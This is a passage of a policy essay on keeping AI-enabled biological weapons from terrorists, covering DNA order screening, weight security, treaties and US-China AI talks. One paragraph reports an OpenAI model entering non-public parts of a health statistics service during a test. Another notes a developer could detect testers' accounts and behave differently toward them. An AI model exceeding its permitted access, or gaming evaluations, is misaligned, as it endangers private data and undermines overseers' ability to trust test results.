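RAND thought that the fifth level would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its stricter security should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not a state programme aimed specifically at the company. That is roughly RAND's third level. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives staff more time to notice a theft in progress. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each of its capability thresholds, so outsiders can see the company's targets but not whether it has met them. Anthropic's decision in November 2026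 to delay training its next model, partly for security reasons, suggests that it did not consider its protection good enough for that model.

States are the most likely to steal model weights. They have the skill and patience, they can run a very large model, and they gain the most from a rival's technology. A terrorist group would find it much easier to download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best, or to use a hosted one through a reseller or a stolen access code. Ordinary criminals are a more plausible threat than terrorists because they could demand a ransom for the weights or sell them. The Russian-speaking criminal's attacks show that some criminals already target AI companies.

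A state that stole weights would normally keep them to itself, because sharing them would give up the advantage. Terrorists would then be no better off. But states sometimes lose control of their secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, a program that disrupted hospitals and companies in about 150 countries. If stolen weights leaked in the same way, a leading model would become openly available without the usual lag of several months.

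## Screening of DNA orders and other physical barriers

Once a capable model's weights are public, no AI company can stop people from using it. But an attacker who has learned all they can from the model still has to obtain materials and work with them. Attackers must pass each of these barriers in turn, so a strong check on materials can make up for a weak one on AI. Owens reports that disrupting access to materials is one of nine measures RAND proposed in August 2026.

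Policymakers pay most attention to one material, synthetic DNA. Biologists once had to take DNA from living things, but they can now order any sequence online from companies that make it. They use it in vaccines, gene therapies and much basic research. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private companies began to develop ways of checking orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

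*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for concentrating on DNA. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening, so they are not neutral. With research partners, they compared more than 200 points at which society could try to stop an attacker, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it. Sellers can also learn much more about a buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes, because they can compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens. Long, accurate pieces of DNA are difficult enough to make that only about 200 companies worldwide sell them.

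### How a provider checks an order

A DNA provider that screens orders makes two checks before shipping. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The provider also checks the customer, for example their employer, publications and any sanctions against them. If either check raises a doubt, an employee may ask the customer to explain the work, and the provider then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. A match with a dangerous virus does not by itself show that the customer intends harm, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of such viruses.

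Providers can also keep records of what they sold and to whom. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the text of an open letter to American legislators, argues that records help investigators trace a threat that got past screening, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know they could be traced.

Checking the sequence is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking the customer costs more because people do most of it. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would equal 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A researcher who buys from three companies currently goes through three customer checks. A shared credential would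 reduce this to one, and would most help researchers who struggle to prove they are legitimate, such as those at new companies or little-known universities.

Providers have also lacked an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence. A company that uses too broad a definition annoys its customers, but too narrow a definition may miss a threat. According to IFP, industry and advisory bodies asked governments for a detailed list for nearly twenty years without getting one. In 2024 providers, toolmakers and scientists formed a consortium to write their own, and it has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences.

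### One supplier that does not screen

DNA screening is a weakest-link good for the same reason as AI safeguards. If 199 of the 200 providers refuse a dangerous order and the last one fills it, the attacker has the DNA. Providers also have little to gain from raising the minimum level of screening. Screening costs them money, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and investigators would find it hard to trace misused DNA to a seller that kept no records. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) adds that voluntary screening gives an advantage to the companies that skip it.

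Much of the industry screens anyway. In 2009 leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). In 2017 the consortium estimated that its members covered about 80% of the world market (Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*). Most companies could still be outside the consortium, since a few large ones can hold most of a market, and an attacker needs only one seller, however small. The estimate is also nine years old and does not measure how well the members screen. A 2025 study suggested that many providers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks.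 Experts disputed its methods, though IFP says that several unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, support the general finding.

IFP nevertheless rejects the weakest-link view. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030 and thinks this would be enough if attackers cannot tell which ones do. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

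The argument is easier to judge with a formula. Let q be the share of providers that screen and e the share of dangerous orders that they catch. Let r be the chance that being caught ends the attacker's efforts, whether through arrest or discouragement. An attacker who picks providers at random and keeps trying then has a

chance of eventual success = (1 − qe) / (1 − qe(1 − r)).

The table assumes that providers which screen catch 90% of dangerous orders.

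| Providers that screen | Attacker's success if half of those caught give up or are arrested | Attacker's success if nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 18% | 11% |

In IFP's own model, which also includes people who never try, patchy screening similarly achieves very little, and the benefit grows quickly once more than 50% or 60% of providers take part. IFP is right that partial coverage is worth having. But in this simple version, going from 80% to 100% still cuts the attacker's chances by more than half, so 80% is a poor place to stop. These results also depend heavily on two assumptions. If nobody acts on the providers' reports, r is zero and a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually. And an attacker who knows of a provider that does not screen succeeds at once, so the minimum rule applies again.

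The comparison with LoJack is weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars, while a terrorist may need only one DNA order. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, someone who steals fifty has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. A single DNA order would almost certainly go through at the same level of coverage.

### American rules

In April 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders. Providers declared for themselves that they screened. President Trump ordered the policy revised or replaced in May 2025, and the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new policy's main terms.

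- Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the screening services and the suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
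- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. The biologist Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story.

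The larger problem is that the policy covers only customers with federal research funding, and a terrorist is unlikely to be one of them. It protects against terrorists only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers also screen everyone else's, which many may do but none is required to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take part.

The policy also conflicts with IFP's idea of keeping attackers in doubt. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that federal health officials will publish the list of certified suppliers. Honest laboratories need such a list to comply, but IFP warned in June that such lists would also help people who want to avoid screening. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the conflict, because a company's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it did not screen.

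Congress has considered such a law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would require the Department of Commerce to issue binding rules. The House has a similar bill. The chief executives of leading AI companies supported a mandate in the open letter of June 2026, but support from DNA manufacturers is more telling because the duties would fall on their industry. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. A mandate would stop competitors from undercutting these companies by not screening. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. NTI wants legislators to merge them and pass the result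 early in that Congress.

### Rules elsewhere

Britain published voluntary guidance for providers and their customers in October 2024, and in 2025 its government named mandatory screening a priority. In a British analysis cited by IFP, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits are avoided pandemic damage, so they depend on how likely such a pandemic is, which nobody knows. But screening would still pay for itself if the benefits were only a third of the estimate.

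The European Commission has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, even though most of that proposal would loosen regulation. New Zealand's government has also introduced screening legislation. IFP's figures on where providers are based suggest how widely these efforts could apply.

| Where providers are based | Share of the world's gene-length DNA providers | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Voluntary, by some leading companies |
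| United States | 25% | A condition of federal research funding; bills for a general mandate |
| European Union | 11% | Voluntary; a mandate proposed |
| Everywhere else | 31% | Varies; Britain and New Zealand plan mandates |

American and European mandates together would reach 36% of providers, fewer than the 50% to 60% at which large benefits begin in IFP's model. Adding China would bring the figure to 69%. Coverage of the rest would have to come from voluntary screening and from smaller countries. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers in poorer countries are under no mandate to screen, often because their governments have not yet taken up the subject.

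Trade can extend the effect of a country's screening rules beyond its borders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign companies may adopt screening without any treaty, to keep access to American buyers. IFP knows of at least one German provider that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This incentive does not apply to a company with no American customers.

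Common standards would help companies satisfy several governments at once. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers a free, open-source screening tool and is helping to draft a minimum standard for checking customers, which governments could write into law. IBBIS cannot compel anyone to use either, but it lowers the cost of screening, which matters most to small companies with thin profits.

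### Machines and laboratories

Some laboratories no longer need to order DNA because they can make it themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. No outside company then sees each request unless the machine reports it. Few laboratories have a synthesiser so far, but the machines are improving. They raise a policy question similar to the one about AI models. A synthesiser that makes any sequence its owner requests is like an open-weight model, because the manufacturer loses control of it once it is sold. One that needs permission for each job is more like a hosted model.

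The new American policy uses the second arrangement. A machine bought under it may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. The policy does not cover machines already in use, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange them. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told *Science* that this leaves a risk of misuse. IFP points out that building controls into new machines is far easier than adding them to thousands of old ones, which is a reason to act while there are few. Yet Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that in November they could not find anyone working full-time on the problem.

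Contract research organisations run experiments for paying clients, and automated or cloud laboratories use robots that clients direct over the internet. Both let people commission work they could not do themselves. A lack of hands-on skill seems to have held back past attackers, so these laboratories may become more important as AI removes the knowledge barrier. In the Brookings essays, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian argues that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

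Contract laboratories are also well placed to notice misuse, because they see the experiment rather than just an order for DNA, and can ask what it is for. Governments would have to decide which clients and projects need a closer look, who reviews requests when robots do the work, and when a suspicion outweighs the confidentiality that drug companies pay for. These questions have received much less attention than the screening of DNA orders. Sentinel Bio began a programme on them, and on the supply of live pathogens, only in November 2026.

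### What screening misses

Screening software works mainly by comparing orders with known threats, so it may not recognise a new one. A 2025 study in *Science* reported that screening tools had failed to flag some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins, and that a patch then improved detection. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that lists of known threats will miss more AI-designed agents over time, and recommends a standard screening system that itself uses AI. Developers are already working on tools that predict what a sequence might do instead of looking for a match. IFP thinks this is less urgent than getting more companies to screen, because better software has no effect at companies that do not use it.

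Gronvall objects that the American policy concentrates on synthetic DNA, while dangerous pathogens can come from other sources. Screening would also do little to stop a trusted scientist with a good reason to order sensitive material, like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. IFP knows of no biological weapon made with synthetic DNA, so the best evidence that providers face a serious threat is indirect.

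Supporters reply that an incomplete barrier can still be useful. Someone who places a suspicious order gives a company a name, an address and a record of what they wanted, months before any attack, and cannot be sure the order will go unnoticed. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who criticises several gaps in the new American policy, still expects it to make DNA harder to misuse. The supporters' argument is strongest for amateurs and people working alone, who have no institution to vouch for them and may need several attempts. The threat of prison may not deter an attacker who expects to die, but the police can still stop that person if a report reaches them in time.

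The objections therefore count more against relying on screening alone than against screening itself, which costs a dollar or two per customer. That judgement could change if AI made it much easier to get past the checks. Monrad and colleagues, who have funded much of this work, accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then move their funding elsewhere. For now they are also trying to build better ways to pass warnings to the police.

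## International rules and the talks between the United States and China

Even if America and Europe required DNA sellers to screen orders, many sellers elsewhere could still skip the checks. A strict AI law likewise binds only the companies under its jurisdiction. Governments therefore have an interest in one another's rules. Two international agreements already require states to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, but both long predate AI systems that can give advice on virology.

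### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The ban covers any germ or toxin in a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification, so it depends on purpose and needs no list of organisms. For example, a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The ban also applies to biological weapons designed with the help of AI. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, conclude that a definition based on intent can adapt to future technology.

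The Biological Weapons Convention restricts terrorists only through its member governments. Each member promises not to transfer biological weapons to anyone, and to prohibit and prevent their development on its own territory by whatever measures it considers necessary. A government that let a company sell an AI model without safeguards would not clearly break either promise, because the company would be supplying advice rather than pathogens. *Biotechnologies and the treaty gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes a wider mismatch between the treaty and current biotechnology. The negotiators were thinking of state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, but universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now have many of the relevant skills.

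The Convention has no inspectors. Equipment that grows germs for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so it is hard to say what an inspector should look for. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts considered restrictions on breweries. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, so the two countries settled for a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until defectors exposed it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) links this failure to the lack of verification and to excessive trust in states' reports about themselves.

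Members later spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. A member that suspects another can still complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only about four people work full-time for the Convention, compared with about 500 at the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, considers it an immediate priority to strengthen the Convention and calls its resources meagre.

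In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, welcomed the opening but thought the Convention's members would have to change too. Software could help search satellite images, publications and trade records. But secret weapons laboratories are presumably rare, so most of the laboratories it flagged would be innocent, just as most AI customers who show warning signs are. Someone would still have to visit every flagged laboratory.

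### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, was exposed for selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution is about non-state actors and binds every UN member, including those that never joined the Convention. It requires each state to do the following:

- Give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
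- Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
- Control the materials, equipment and technology that could go into the weapons, by keeping account of them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent at least one report on their laws to the committee that oversees the resolution, but reporting takes little effort. The committee, made up of the Security Council's fifteen members and supported by a small group of experts, mostly records which laws exist. It does not test whether anyone enforces them, and it cannot punish a state that has none. Its reviews have found large gaps in the control of biological materials. According to the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' preparedness for epidemics, more than 90% of countries had no national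 oversight of dual-use research. Some of them lack the money or staff to do better.

The resolution requires states to control technology that could be used to design or make the weapons, but only if an international arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A sufficiently capable AI model could arguably qualify once it is listed. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the American list, with an exemption for published weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the order that made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in June 2026 was also an export control. A government can evidently treat a model as controlled technology. But as long as each state writes its own list,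 an attacker can look for a supplier in a state that has not listed the model.

States' duty to outlaw help for terrorists already covers help from AI companies, though these laws normally apply only to people who help knowingly, not to those who are careless. The Security Council could go further without a new treaty by adding models above a capability threshold to the resolution. This would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It would not require new inspectors, but without them the committee would again be comparing laws on paper, and a state with a perfect law could still have companies whose models answer almost anything.

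### Could states treat AI like nuclear technology?

*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues for a more ambitious arrangement called NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It would limit who has the technology and set agreed norms for those who do. The paper finds that no other international solution has a strong record for powerful technologies with military uses. It finds self-governance and national standards inadequate. Companies and scientists can govern themselves only while their peers' disapproval outweighs what they would gain by breaking the rules, and with advanced AI the gains are probably too large. National standards work better, but competing countries are tempted to lower them.

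Their main concern is competition between states, but the same arrangement could keep dangerous models from terrorists, since a group can hardly misuse a model that no supplier releases. The nuclear record is encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays on non-state actors, credits strict control of materials, national duties to regulate companies and individuals, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng warns that states cannot simply copy this system for AI. Material controls are the hardest of the three to copy because they depend on the physics of the bomb.

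A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Few facilities can produce either, and inspectors can weigh the stock and notice if some is missing. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier. This is less true of training the most capable models, which takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so a rival has a fair chance of spotting an undeclared project by satellite. O'Hanlon's point does hold for running a finished model, which takes a small fraction of those chips. Controlling chips can therefore limit the number of developers, but it does little about people who download the models those developers publish.

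AI models are harder to contain than uranium because they can be copied without giving up the original, and nobody can count the copies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. If an AI treaty kept a similar promise by giving governments the weights of a leading model, a single careless government could leak them, as one recipient did with Meta's LLaMA. Access to a hosted service would be safer, but governments might not accept a service that the US government can switch off, as it did in June 2026.

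Private companies also own the leading models, and some of their commercial decisions are in effect foreign policy. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos. A treaty between states would work only if each state could make its companies comply, as Resolution 1540 already requires for weapons materials.

A treaty promise that no company will publish the weights of a model above a given threshold would be easy to monitor, since any violation would be public on the day it happened and anybody could download the model and test it. But nobody could then recall the copies, so the promise protects people only if the threat of a penalty deters developers from publishing. If a state secretly passed the weights to an ally, however, other states might never find out.

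### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Such a treaty would achieve little without both the United States and China, whose companies develop nearly all of the most capable models. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result. The White House spoke of addressing the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation.

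The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Zheng adds that the two sides saw the threat differently and that the American government was about to change. The only agreement that year came in November in Lima, where Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

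Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Before Trump visited Beijing the following month, analysts listed new AI-designed biological weapons among the two leaders' shared worries, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His statement remains the clearest sign that the talks might deal with criminals and terrorists.

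The Chinese version did not mention non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed a dialogue and talked about AI's development, its governance and the progress of civilisation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not formally announced any dialogue by then, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

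Officials held the first session of the AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry confirmed the session but disclosed little about it (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit. One item establishes a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps in almost the same words, but called AI "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought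 no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the small steps worthwhile.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not set a date for the November exchange. Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but neither subject was on China's public list. The checks could cover help with biological weapons.

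Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told an interviewer that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The US government had also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week.

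| Meeting | What the two sides announced on AI | Form | Did anyone mention non-state actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both leaders affirmed it | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Remarks by officials | Bessent did |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Two separate published statements | No |
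| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's account the next day | No |

The two governments have published no signed agreement on AI. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors has not appeared in any official text since he described it in May, and the public agenda has moved towards military decisions and incidents. The governments may still discuss non-state actors in their dialogue, since the phrase "risks and benefits" covers almost any subject. Trump and Xi can raise the issue again in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

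### What the two countries could do together

The most detailed public proposals for cooperation against non-state actors come from people outside government. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a "Track II" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts who may influence their governments but cannot make commitments for them. In the collection, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes three joint measures, and three colleagues respond.

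Chan's most important proposal is a common set of safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on the answers they give about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. People seeking to misuse AI could then no longer choose between American and Chinese models based on which have weaker safeguards. Qi Haotian suggests starting with limits for chemistry and biology, which the two countries would adopt in parallel.

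Compliance with guidelines of this kind is much easier to check than compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because anyone can send requests to a hosted model. Suppose the guidelines require a hosted model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, and a foreign institute sends it 400 of them. A model that refuses 99% will answer about four, and one that refuses only 95% will answer about 20. If the institute complains whenever it gets ten or more answers, it will wrongly flag the compliant model less than 1% of the time and miss the noncompliant one less than 1% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent. Real failures tend to cluster in certain subjects, so a careful tester would send more requests. The American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have already shown that one country can examine another's models.

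Tests of this kind have limits. A developer might learn to recognise the testers' accounts and treat them more strictly than other accounts. Chinese testers cannot easily examine American models that companies do not offer in China, or that only selected partners may use. Putting questions to a model also will not reveal whether the company monitors its customers' accounts or reports suspects to the police.

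Chan also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their requests, patterns of behaviour and who they might be. In one respect this would be a smaller step than a treaty, because American and Chinese police already cooperate on some crimes. The two governments reported in September that joint work against drug traffickers had led to dozens of arrests in both countries, and Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against online fraud had also produced results.

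Neither government could easily tell whether the other was sharing everything it had. They could partly check when companies in both countries have noticed the same people. If American companies know of 20 misusers who also tried Chinese models, and the Chinese reports name 15 of them, the exchange is working. If the reports name only two, either Chinese companies notice very little or their government is holding back, and the Americans could not tell which. Both governments would also hesitate to share evidence that reveals how they detect misuse. Neither would be keen to investigate its own researchers, and some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases had military links. Sharing would probably work best against groups that both countries regard as criminals, such as fraud gangs and terrorists without state backing.

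His last proposal is for emergency hotlines. A terrorist group might attack one country and make the other look responsible, and a quick conversation could prevent retaliation against the wrong party. The incident channel agreed in Washington resembles Chan's proposal, although Bessent said it was meant to warn of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. The same article gives an example of why such criteria would be hard to draw up. During a test in June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no sign that it had opened any patient's records. It is unclear whether a government should report an event like that to a rival.

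Officials can send routine messages to check that a hotline works, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War, but they cannot check whether anyone will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If a government keeps quiet about an incident, the other side will learn of it only from the press, the company involved or its own intelligence services.

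Qi accepts Chan's proposals with conditions. He thinks cooperation should deal with specific dangers, such as break-ins at hospitals or help with designing pathogens, so that the countries need not agree about politics first. It should advance in small steps that build working relationships between officials. It should also not hold back poorer countries' use of AI, as he fears broad limits on the spread of technology would. Qi doubts that governments can manage alone, because companies, researchers and cloud firms run most of the systems involved. He compares the cooperation needed to the networks of laboratories and health authorities that warn one another of outbreaks.

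O'Hanlon finds Chan's measures sensible but questions whether they are enough. He suggests checking who has access to advanced tools for making DNA, and "societal verification" of what top scientists are doing, which in arms control usually means relying on colleagues and the public to report suspicious work. That could help where there are no inspectors, since defectors revealed the Soviet programme. But it depends on scientists being able to speak without fear and recognising what the work is for, which most of Biopreparat's researchers did not. O'Hanlon thinks such measures will succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to settle their dispute. Cooperation against terrorists may be delayed for a long time if it has to wait for that.

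### Whether two countries are enough

Zheng sees cooperation between China and the United States as necessary but far from sufficient. AI is cheap, easy to copy and in wide commercial use, so people who want to misuse it and cannot get help in either country will look for it in a third. He wants the two governments to agree on "red lines" for the use of AI and then promote them through regional bodies and the UN. The UN has already set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and Zheng wants both to address misuse by non-state actors and specify what states must do to prevent it.

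How long an agreement between the two countries could work depends on when a developer elsewhere releases a model above the capability threshold. If that model's safeguards were as weak as those of the French company Mistral in the BioTIER test, misusers could easily get around the agreement by using it. American and Chinese companies are well ahead of everyone else, so it could be some time before other countries had to join. But published weights shorten that time, because a company in any country can use them to offer an American or Chinese model as its own service, with fewer safeguards.

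Zheng's red lines would also need checking. Both countries could keep a promise to make hosted models refuse certain requests, and check compliance by testing each other's models as described above. A general declaration that terrorists must not have dangerous AI would be easier to sign, but almost no conduct would violate it. Declarations can still be useful. Zheng concedes that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was largely symbolic, but takes it as proof that rivals can agree about unacceptable risks. He also asked for the dialogue to be revived, and the talks have since resumed, in 2026.

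### Lewis's objection and the best reply

James Lewis wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis on 31 August 2026 that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He argues that such agreements require a shared fear, a shared will to act on it and a limited number of participants. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders into a generation of arms treaties, but nothing comparable has happened with AI. In his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and China believes it can manage them without pausing development.

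As Lewis argues, more participants make agreement harder. If each party would independently consent with a probability of 80%, two parties would agree 64% of the time. Adding Russia, India and the European Union, which Lewis expects would want to take part, lowers the figure to 33%. He expects even less from talks at the UN, where almost 200 states take part. But only the fifteen members of the Security Council voted on Resolution 1540, which binds nearly 200 states. Lewis would first look at what existing agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, need. Trump's rejection of global AI rules makes an American vote for a stronger resolution unlikely at present, though he has endorsed enforcing the Convention.

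Lewis also suspects that China would enter negotiations mainly to slow the United States down. In earlier arms talks, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Either side could do the same in AI talks. A limit on the computing power used in training would mostly restrict American companies, which have more of it, and a limit on publishing model weights would mostly restrict Chinese ones. A requirement that models refuse to help with biological weapons is more neutral, because it applies equally to every hosted model.

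Some of his argument concerns a different danger. Lewis points out that biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the people who use them, and that AI does not change this. That is a good reason for a general to leave them alone, but a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not be put off. Lewis's claim that nobody has used such weapons, apart from one attack on salad bars and one on a subway, also leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001. (The subway attack was chemical.)

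The best reply comes from MacCarthy and Schonander, who had argued in July that the two countries do not need an agreement. They want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, with no concessions on either side. Each government would adopt a safeguard because it thought it worthwhile, as both did when they decided to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore reject proposals to trade limits on Chinese AI for limits on American AI, and think it too early to negotiate red lines. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and real experts, to avoid a repeat of Geneva. Other countries could join later.

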